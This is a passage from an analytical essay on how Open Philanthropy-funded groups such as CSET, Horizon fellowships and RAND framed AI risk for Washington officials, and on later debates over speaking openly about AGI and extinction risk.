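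On the program's official page, the foundation left out the word "longtermism" and the alignment criterion. It wrote that managing the "long-term societal impacts" of technologies such as AI was one of its top priorities, and that the program was for people interested in those impacts. The page's criteria were expertise, good writing and an interest in building coalitions. Neither text mentions AGI, transformative AI or catastrophe.

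A Senate chief of staff who looked up the program would therefore have learned who funded it and that the funder cared about the long-term effects of AI. The foundation also chose fellows partly because they shared its priorities, and it based its AI spending on a forecast of change as big as the Industrial Revolution. Both facts were on public websites, but he would not have found them without a reason to look further. There is no public record of what the foundation's staff told host offices in conversation.

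The forum post also said that the foundation expected to weigh "soft skills" more heavily than knowledge. It reassured applicants that "technology expertise" was a looser concept in Washington than in San Francisco, and suggested that someone from health tech could usually pass as having experience relevant to AI or biosecurity. That may be true, and it is probably good career advice, but host offices might have wanted to know it, since the programs were promoted on the grounds that offices lacked people who understood the technology.

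Horizon's public wording is blander. A call for applications posted by Rutgers University in 2026 offers fellows work on "artificial intelligence, biotechnology, and other emerging technologies". Fellows choose which offices to pursue, and the host fully supervises and directs their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon told the Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideology. If that is true, it dropped the part of Open Philanthropy's program that came closest to a test of belief.

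### From CSET to the White House

Fellows were mostly newcomers, while CSET's senior staff went into government at a much higher level. In 2019 the center's funder, Open Philanthropy, listed preparing CSET's staff and students for "key roles within the policy community" among the center's primary goals.

| Person | Role at CSET | Government posts | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security; deputy director for national security at the White House science office; coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council | March 2021 to June 2022 |
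| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI project | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; later White House special adviser on AI | Hired during Matheny's time there |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; counselor to the Secretary of Commerce | Biden administration |

Open Philanthropy had based its support for CSET partly on Matheny's leadership, but renewed the funding five months after he joined the White House. It evidently did not think his departure had damaged the center.

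Matheny hired Buchanan himself. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, and the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, paid some of its fellows directly.

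The Examiner complained that both men came from a center funded by Moskovitz, who invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, and that they pursued policies Anthropic liked. Its main example was the restriction of chip exports to China. The timing fits this theory poorly, because CSET recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020, before Moskovitz invested, and the Anthropic letter that the Examiner cites dates from 2025. The Examiner also conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

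### What Politico reported

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary in Fortune (Lazzaro, 2023). The placements are well documented. The foundation's grant page names its first 15 fellows and their hosts, and Horizon also listed its fellows on its website.

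Lazzaro also described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence" and the fellows as directly influencing AI policy. These are inferences that need separate evidence. Influencing policy is a policy fellow's job, so the charge depends on whether fellows pushed their offices toward the funder's views, and the evidence for that is thin. The strongest evidence came later, in the Examiner's article on Horizon. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the agency that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also introduced a bill on chip sales while he had a Horizon fellow or shortly after. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

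Another criticism was that the money drew attention to the wrong problems. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Matsakis described a set of new groups worried mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. She saw plenty of good arguments against making this the main focus of AI policy, and she advised lawmakers to seek views from outside the "bubble". A congressional aide who spends a month on speculative dangers has a month less for other problems, such as software that screens job applicants unfairly. But a funded fellow also adds staff time that the office would otherwise have lacked. The objection is stronger when fellows choose the topics than when their hosts do.

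Matsakis also interviewed Daniel Colson, whose Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had already met with two dozen lawmakers. He told her that the institute focused mainly on "what AI lab leaders call the development of superintelligence". His initial donors were anonymous. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, named the donor and the recipients but described the subject as emerging technology.

### RAND and the executive order

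In a December 2023 follow-up, Politico reported that staff at RAND, the large research organization Matheny had run since leaving the White House, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's October executive order on AI. This account of the article comes from a hostile reader, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, in a September 2024 letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz was most interested in Section 4 of the order, which required developers of the most capable models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

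There is good evidence that RAND helped. According to the Examiner, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Cruz added that the order covered all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress that September. That alone would prove little, since others were proposing similar things.

RAND's replies did not fully deny involvement in the order. According to Cruz, a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This is compatible with what Matheny told his staff, because colleagues could have done the drafting without him.

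Nobody has documented that Open Philanthropy asked for any of it. Cruz put the foundation's 2023 funding for RAND at $16 million, while The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives $25 million. A large gift makes the recipient attentive to the donor but does not show who wrote which clause. Cruz's letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong. The money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted that the foundation was an early backer of OpenAI.

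Cruz had a better point about Matheny, who sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic while his organization was advising the government on rules for companies like it. That is a familiar kind of conflict of interest, and it does not depend on anyone's views about AGI.

### The replies

Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum. Someone close to the institute said that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism and that some have published essays attacking its apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, whatever their private opinions.

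Open Philanthropy's position is clearest in the 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, although they were not responding to Politico. They said the foundation had funded many people who disagreed with it about the risks of AI, and called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". As an example, they cited two studies by groups it had funded, which gave conflicting evidence on whether AI models help people make biological weapons. They also said the foundation pays for fellowships in government offices. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

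Other funders with less of a stated philosophy have paid for White House staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described Politico's earlier finding that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of the White House science office's chief of staff. Schmidt Futures is the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission on which Matheny served and had large investments in AI companies. The comparison shows that Open Philanthropy's methods were normal by Washington's fairly low standards.

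### Whether the funder hid anything

The best evidence against concealment is that the accusers' footnotes cite pages the organizations had published themselves. Cruz's staff cited two pages on Open Philanthropy's website for the RAND money and Horizon's list of fellows for the placements. Since 2019, the CSET grant page had linked to the foundation's case for working on advanced AI. An organization that wanted to hide its influence would not usually publish the sums, the names and a link to its reasons.

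Those two RAND grants were titled "Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research" and "Emerging Technology Initiatives". Their purpose, which Cruz quoted, was work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Anyone who read only the titles would have thought the grants were about near-term technology, because the funder's actual concern appeared a few lines further down.

The case for calling this concealment is that disclosure is supposed to reach the people being influenced, and a legislative aide working beside a fellow does not read grant databases. The foundation wrote most frankly for an audience that already agreed with it. Horizon's assurance that hosts direct the work, even if true, answers only part of the worry, because the foundation had no need to instruct fellows if it had selected them for sharing its priorities. If a sugar company paid for nutrition fellows,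 told applicants it wanted people aligned with its priorities, and told host offices it cared about food and health, most offices would feel misled when they found out, even if every word had been public. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the sugar company stands to make money, whereas the foundation was acting on a belief about danger.

Horizon's funding has also become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants from an account and the filing names only the manager. The stated purpose of the larger sum is "health". Nothing suggests impropriety, but an office could not have learned from the filings who paid for its fellow that year.

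On balance, "hidden agenda" is too strong for what Open Philanthropy did. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses Moskovitz's foundation and other donors of using "captive think tanks". That accusation does not fit a funder that published its grants, or a fellowship program that placed more people with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats. But the foundation told host offices less about its reasons than it told applicants, and it could have fixed this by copying one sentence from the forum post to the program page. It may have left the sentence out because "longtermism" would have meant nothing to a Senate aide, or because it would have put some offices off, but the texts don't show which.

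Horizon still described its field as "emerging technologies" in 2026, when people in Washington were openly discussing AGI, so perhaps it never chose the phrase mainly to hide an interest in AGI. The phrase also covers biotechnology, and Horizon places people who work in that field.

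## How the choice was judged after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2025 members of Congress were asking about superintelligence in hearings. Interviewers began asking people who had left AGI out of their policy work how they now viewed the early years. Campaigners who raise human extinction in every meeting accused policy groups of wasting the years when a warning would have helped most. Nearly all the evidence on either side dates from 2023 or later, which is a serious problem because the argument is about 2019.

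### How the subject became respectable

In her 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Toner recalled how strange it was for OpenAI's founders to start a company to build AGI around 2015. She said AGI was "really not the kind of thing that you talked about in Polite Society", even among machine learning researchers, and that DeepMind was about the only place where serious researchers discussed it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

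These memories make it more plausible that CSET avoided the subject to protect its credibility. But they describe researchers rather than congressional aides, and people who held an unpopular view may remember the hostility as worse than it was. Axios's September 2025 headline about a risk "you could not really talk about" referred to AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, so it doesn't support this explanation.

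In an interview recorded in September 2025, Toner told 80,000 Hours that the "really huge shift" on Capitol Hill came after ChatGPT. She said many members of Congress needed to learn what AI was in 2023, but some had started asking about superintelligence in the six to twelve months before the interview. Rob Wiblin, the host, thought their questions could almost have come out of a MIRI report.

She wasn't sure why this had happened, but guessed that people had become better at discussing AI and that two publications had given them something definite to argue about. One was *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI running out of control. The other was "AI as Normal Technology", in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will behave like other technologies. She also thought company heads had made the subject easier to raise, for example when Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that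 his company was on a path to superintelligence. She did not credit think tanks with the change, although she was running one and had an obvious reason to do so.

CSET's own vocabulary also changed. Its annual report for 2024 contained none of the usual terms for advanced AI, but by September 2025 two of its senior China researchers, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, had published a short post about AGI. They were responding to op-eds by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who had argued that America was wrongly fixated on AGI while China sensibly concentrated on applications. Hannas and Chang replied that China was pursuing both.

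The Chinese sources are hard to read on this point because Chinese has one term for both AGI and "general purpose AI", the more mundane kind with many uses. Toner called this "very unhelpful". A translator has to decide which one an official in Beijing means, which requires thinking about AGI. CSET had made studying Chinese AI one of its main jobs in 2019, so at least some work on AGI would have fitted its near-term brief.

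CSET had also held a workshop on automating AI research, which could lead to AI improving itself. CSET's earlier papers on accidents had not covered that automation. A paper from the workshop was due within months.

Other parts of the government had changed less. Toner said that military discussions were still about AI as a tool, and that systems acting on their own judgment were "sort of too sci-fi for the military at this point". She called the view that companies could build AGI soon "a relatively insular set of beliefs still", at least among governments.

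She was also still adjusting her words to suit her audience. She had recently suggested replacing "alignment" with "steerability", because people who hear "alignment" ask what the AI should be aligned to and miss the more basic problem that developers can't reliably direct these systems at all. She then decided that "steerability" was flawed too, because it also describes a chatbot that plays along with whatever a user wants. She had adjusted her wording in a similar way in 2019 with "advanced statistics", but this time she was trying to explain a danger of advanced AI.

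### What Toner believed at the time

Toner also said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that when she started working on AI, around 2015 or 2016, she thought it plausible that people would build very advanced systems within a couple of decades, and likely enough to be worth preparing for. That counted as a short timeline then. So this subject, which she told Wiblin in 2019 she read about on weekends, was a large part of why she worked on AI.

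Her 2019 comparisons of AI to technologies such as electricity could still have been sincere. She said her motive was never a belief that AI was "definitely gonna kill us". She expected a technological transformation in her lifetime, as large as others in history and probably both good and bad, and she wanted to help it go better.

She told Wiblin in 2025 that she liked acting as a translator between the Bay Area's "weirdo existential risk community" and Washington's more conventional security specialists. She said CSET's mixture of staff was useful for a reason besides credibility, because the debate needs people who take AGI and human extinction seriously but didn't come out of the circles where those ideas started. People from those circles share assumptions that they find hard to notice. Wiblin gave an example from the 2000s, when many of them thought that AI would probably improve itself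 very fast with little compute, and that power would therefore end up concentrated whatever anyone did.

Toner's argument is a pretty good defense of hiring defense analysts and China specialists, but a weaker defense of CSET's early output. She made it conditional on the newcomers being willing to engage with the strange questions, and CSET's papers before 2022 show little sign that its staff had started to do so.

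She claimed "a little bit of credit" for the number of organizations now doing technically informed work on AI and national security, since CSET had been early. The claim is reasonable, but CSET's early start didn't secure lasting support for its conclusions. When the center started in 2019, she said, people in Washington commonly thought that skilled immigration helped the economy but was purely a risk to security. CSET set out to show the security benefits. Under the second Trump administration, she said, that argument "just gets lost in the broader push to be anti-immigrant". She ranked the deterrence of skilled immigrants and the cuts to science funding as the most damaging things the administration had done to American competitiveness. CSET had chosen a subject that officials already cared about and made its case in their terms, but the officials in charge a few years later adopted the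 opposite policy. An argument about AGI might have fared no better, but CSET's choice of subject was less safe than it had looked.

### What the funder says now

Berger and Oehlsen described Open Philanthropy's early approach as a response to how little was known. When it began working on AI safety in 2015, few other philanthropists were involved and there were few obvious ways to help. The foundation therefore paid for research, institutions and training.

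This account is believable because it matches what the foundation wrote at the time. Berger and Oehlsen quote the questions Muehlhauser raised in a 2020 post about whether stricter regulation or faster progress would do good or harm. But they leave out Karnofsky's fear in 2016 that publicity about catastrophic risk would backfire and turn AI researchers hostile.

By 2025 the foundation had more or less reversed itself on publicity. Berger and Oehlsen list "building broad public awareness" of where AI is heading and of its risks among the work they find valuable, along with good journalism on the subject. They don't say whether the earlier caution had been a mistake or whether conditions had changed, though conditions certainly had. They point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called reducing catastrophic risk from AI a global priority comparable to avoiding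 nuclear war. Hostility from researchers was a smaller worry once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best known, had moved their work toward safety. But Karnofsky had been right that attention would bring opposition, since Berger and Oehlsen report "new and well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts.

The foundation has also changed how it talks about rivalry. In 2019 it agreed with Danzig that security officials were too focused on technological superiority. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". The two views are compatible, since a lead may be worth having even though it doesn't prevent accidents.

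Berger and Oehlsen also say that proposed rules aimed at smaller harms often seem overly restrictive, and that they are usually skeptical of regulation that won't reduce the worst risks. This view fits poorly with near-term framing. If an adviser persuades a senator that the danger of AI lies in face recognition misidentifying people, the senator will sensibly write a bill about face recognition. A funder that wants governments to focus on the risk of losing control of AI has to let someone discuss that risk with them.

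### Soares and the seven security professionals

Nate Soares of MIRI made the general case for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He complained that people who fear superintelligence go into meetings and talk about something they think will sound more acceptable, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. He thought this was "useless at best", because it directs attention away from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that something is off. In the replies he added that it uses up the speaker's credibility, since an official who hears about bioweapons for a year may be exasperated when the same visitor comes back to say that everyone is going to die.

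He didn't name CSET. He was criticizing a wider group, including friends who had helped write a California bill. But his argument applies to any program whose staff or funders worried about AGI and talked to officials about other things.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to say what they really thought, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was a much bigger worry, and that this might start within three years.

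Soares also counted endorsements for the book. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. CSET was trying to win over the same audience, and the response was much better than a cautious adviser would have predicted.

Seven is a tiny sample, and Soares didn't explain how he chose them. Other responses were more mixed. Famous people he emailed without an introduction mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. This reluctance matters less to a think tank than to an author, because a think tank does much of its work in private meetings. If officials are willing to hear about superintelligence there, an adviser can raise it with little risk.

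The dispute over California's SB 1047 is a better test, because the people involved drew opposite lessons from it. According to Soares, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to write stronger rules to match. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived in a milder form.

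Soares thought that politicians had misunderstood the purpose of AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that it would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have". Both treated AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thought this was natural, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would not respond by asking for annual reports.

A skeptic replied by asking who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weak one. Soares conceded much of this. He recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have influenced this memory.

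Later events support the drafters on the question of passing laws. After the veto, Newsom set up an expert commission, and Senator Scott Wiener based a new, smaller bill, SB 53, on its report. By September 2025 the bill had passed the legislature with far less of a fight, and Newsom was signaling that he would sign it. Toner called it an "astonishing triumph of sensible policymaking over distorted rhetoric", while acknowledging that it would achieve less than SB 1047 might have if everything had gone as its supporters hoped. The bill's passage doesn't answer Soares's point about the conversation, because a modest law can pass even if most legislators have no idea why its authors wanted it.

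His friend also objected that the success of courage in 2025 didn't show it would have worked in 2023. This objection, which Soares put in a footnote, matters most for the earlier programs. Another reply went further, attributing the new openness in Washington "almost entirely" to better AI. Soares disagreed. He said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people arguing with members of Congress had caused part of the shift. He may be right about that, but his earliest evidence comes from more than six months after ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't show how the same staff would have treated him in 2019.

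### Alfour and the 112 lawmakers

Gabriel Alfour made a harsher version of the charge in February 2026, in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He started the main campaign of ControlAI, an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. According to Alfour (2026), many experts had told the group beforehand that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some had recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates touching on extinction risk and a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

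Alfour thinks the experts were wrong to see persuasion as the obstacle. Most of the lawmakers he met had never heard of AGI, and once someone told them about it, they were easy to persuade because they wanted to stay alive. He blames a habit he calls "the Spectre". Whenever someone in the AI safety world might tell the public or the government about the risk of extinction, the community comes up with something more respectable to do, such as testing models or working at a think tank that almost never mentions the subject. As a result, he says, ordinary people and elites are hearing the warning "10 years too late".

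One reader counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on the list of supporters. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found one speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found nothing or only remarks about deepfakes and data centers. Another motion about AI had attracted 33 signatures that month, which suggested to the reader that a few dozen MPs will sign most things critical of AI.

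Alfour answered that he had only meant to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians were willing to hear. He is convincing on that point. If all 112 supporters were among the lawmakers his group had briefed, up to three in four of those lawmakers signed a statement that he had been told would get him laughed out of the room. His larger claim, that this approach works better than the alternatives he attacks, needs evidence of changed policy, since a lawmaker risks very little by signing.

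Alfour says the document he shares most with politicians is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which company heads and leading academics signed. When CSET opened in 2019, an official who asked what the experts thought would instead have found the Stanford panel, the White House report and JASON, all dismissive to some degree. A reader who broadly supported Alfour added that technical research also helps campaigners, because they can now show politicians what researchers tried and how it failed. Without that research, the reader argued, a company could say that nobody had looked properly.

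Alfour also makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on results. He says many people consider it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk to work at an AI policy organization without making that belief "abundantly clear". On this view, effectiveness would not excuse the 2019 programs' silence.

How far this criticism applies depends on what each person believed. Most of CSET's analysts don't seem to have expected AGI, so they had no such belief to disclose. Toner thought it was plausible within decades and gave a short, honest answer when Wiblin asked. Matheny is a harder case, because he had worked on threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and then told a government audience not to worry about Skynet. What he said about the systems of 2018 was accurate. Whether he should also have told his listeners about later risks depends on how likely he thought serious trouble was by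 2038, and he doesn't appear to have said.

### Starting with smaller worries

Some people defend near-term framing as a first step. They argue that an adviser can win trust, or a campaigner can win supporters, on a familiar issue and introduce a less familiar one later. There isn't much evidence that this works.

One reply to Soares came from someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, thinking over this strategy. The writer had expected people to join for other reasons and start worrying about extinction later, as many people who become vegan for the environment later accept the moral arguments. PauseAI persuaded the organizers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to AI to share its material, but "literally got zero uptake". Campaigns about copyright also drew little response. The writer now wants every PauseAI protest to put extinction first, whatever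 event prompted it.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI had celebrated, took the opposite view. It argued that people focused on existential risk had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into politics, and that protests about future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

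Both arguments are about the public, but CSET was talking to a few hundred officials. Its version of the strategy would have been to get those officials to listen to it about chips, then use their attention to raise AGI. By 2025 it had their attention and was writing a little about AGI, but many others in Washington were writing about it too.

### Whether talk of AGI misleads

Soares and Alfour assume that an official who learns about superintelligence will want to prevent it. Toner, who has spent more time than either watching what officials do with the idea, is less sure.

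She told Wiblin that she was happy to say the United States was competing with China on AI, but not that the two were in a race. A race has a finish line, and finishing second is worth nothing. AI would fit that description only if the first country to build a self-improving system then pulled permanently ahead. She thought it at least as possible that systems would keep improving and spread gradually through many uses, with no moment of victory. She called treating the race as obvious "a pretty risky proposition", because it makes cutting corners seem sensible.

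The race argument has another weakness. When Wiblin asked whether America was on track to stop China from stealing its best models, she answered "No." A country that expects its rival to copy a model soon after training has less to gain by rushing to train it first. Yet Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project took the race for granted in the AGI memo it sent the president in January 2025, which is among the clearest examples of people in Washington taking AGI seriously.

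Toner also thought that the AI safety community's usual answer to the danger put people off. Members tend to reason that if AI could kill everyone, then only a small and trustworthy group should build it. She said that small groups with enormous power have historically been really bad for everyone else, and that anybody who thinks concentration is necessary ought to be horrified by it. If the people around Open Philanthropy had briefed officials frankly in 2019, they might well have brought this answer along with the warning. A Pentagon official who accepted both could have concluded that the Pentagon was the trustworthy group that should build it.

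Borrowing familiar security language also has drawbacks. Toner has criticized people in AI security for adopting the vocabulary of nuclear non-proliferation, which officials already understood but which implied a policy she thought was wrong. The first system with a given ability needs a great deal of computing power, but within a few years others can match it cheaply. Stopping the spread would therefore require intrusive control over chips and their users, and she doubted that even this would work.

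Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner. If AI is a normal technology, then near-term framing was accurate, and the only unusual thing about CSET is its source of funding. They distinguish what a system can do from what people give it the power to do, and they think people will hand over power slowly. Toner thought they had put into words what most people already assume. She agreed that people were deploying AI fairly cautiously and should continue to, but she doubted that they always would. Her example was war, which their paper had left out. Being much faster than a person helps little in most jobs but is a huge advantage on a battlefield, so commanders have a reason to hand decisions to machines. Scharre had made almost the same point about "flash wars" in 2018, and his argument did not depend on AGI.

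### What frankness could have changed before 2022

CSET launched a little under four years before ChatGPT. Suppose it had spent some of that time telling officials that AGI might be a couple of decades away or less, and that losing control of it was a real possibility.

Readers of the 2016 White House report would have learned little new from think tanks discussing AGI openly, since the report already included a scenario ending in human extinction. They needed a reason to believe it, and in 2019 the reasons were a trend in research results and the judgment of a few specialists. Toner thinks that people who had followed the field since about 2012 saw steady progress, while people who first looked in late 2022 saw a sudden leap. ChatGPT persuaded officials because they could try it themselves, whereas a briefing in 2019 would have had to persuade them with a chart.

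The warning would also have been vague. Toner's proposal for dealing with dangerous uses of AI is for society to build defenses during an "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can foresee a particular ability and when it becomes widely available. She insists that the forecast has to be fairly specific, and that "bioweapons, something something" isn't enough. In 2025 she thought the buffer had clearly begun for AI that helps novices make known biological weapons, but nobody could have said anything so definite about AGI in 2019.

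Governments could have prepared without a precise forecast by hiring people who understood AI, tracking how fast it was improving, and asking who was buying very large numbers of chips. CSET or similar think tanks proposed versions of all three measures without using the term "artificial general intelligence," and Khan's 2021 box even gave the safety of advanced systems as a reason. Speaking openly about AGI might have added urgency, and perhaps money. It would have been essential only for a proposal like the regulator Musk described to the governors, with the power to halt every developer at once, and there is no sign that Congress would have considered one.

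An earlier start would probably have helped diplomacy most, because trust between governments takes years to build. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for talks on AI, the United States sent some of its best technical people. According to Toner, China sent specialists in handling Americans, and they knew almost nothing about AI. She took this as a sign that the groundwork was missing. But American frankness in 2019 could not have made Beijing interested, and American diplomats had their own doubts. In 2015 China had promised to stop stealing trade secrets from American companies, and it is generally thought to have resumed within months.

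AI has improved faster since then than most people expected, but that doesn't show that those who kept quiet were wrong, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. An adviser in 2019 is deciding whether to tell officials about AGI. Telling them loses the adviser 2 units of influence whatever happens, because some of them stop returning calls. If AGI arrives soon, the officials who were told may prepare for it, which is worth 100 units, race to build it, which does 100 units of harm, or do nothing.

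| If AGI arrives soon | Value of telling officials, at a 10% chance of AGI soon | Value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance they prepare, 20% chance they race | −1 | +3 |
| 20% chance they prepare, 30% chance they race | −3 | −7 |

The top left figure is 0.1 × (30 − 20) − 2, and the others are calculated the same way. When officials are more likely to prepare than to race, learning that AGI is close makes telling them a good idea instead of a bad one, and Soares and Alfour have a reasonable argument. When officials are more likely to race, the same news makes telling them look like a worse idea. The speed of AI affects how much the decision matters, but it doesn't show which row of the table describes Washington. The example also gives influence the same value in every case, although an adviser who expected to need it soon would value it more.

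Even the pace of AI progress is less settled than it may seem. Open Philanthropy's forecast runs to 2036, so it could still prove right or wrong. The organizers of CSET's workshop on automating AI research found it surprisingly hard to get people with opposite expectations to make different predictions about the years ahead. People who expected AI to hit limits thought rapid progress meant it would hit them sooner, while those who expected an explosion thought an AI agent's failure to click the right button was a minor fault that would soon be fixed, speeding up progress further.

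The evidence about how officials react is mixed. After hearing about superintelligence, 112 British lawmakers backed a campaign for binding regulation. Schmidt's group asked the American president for something like the Manhattan Project.
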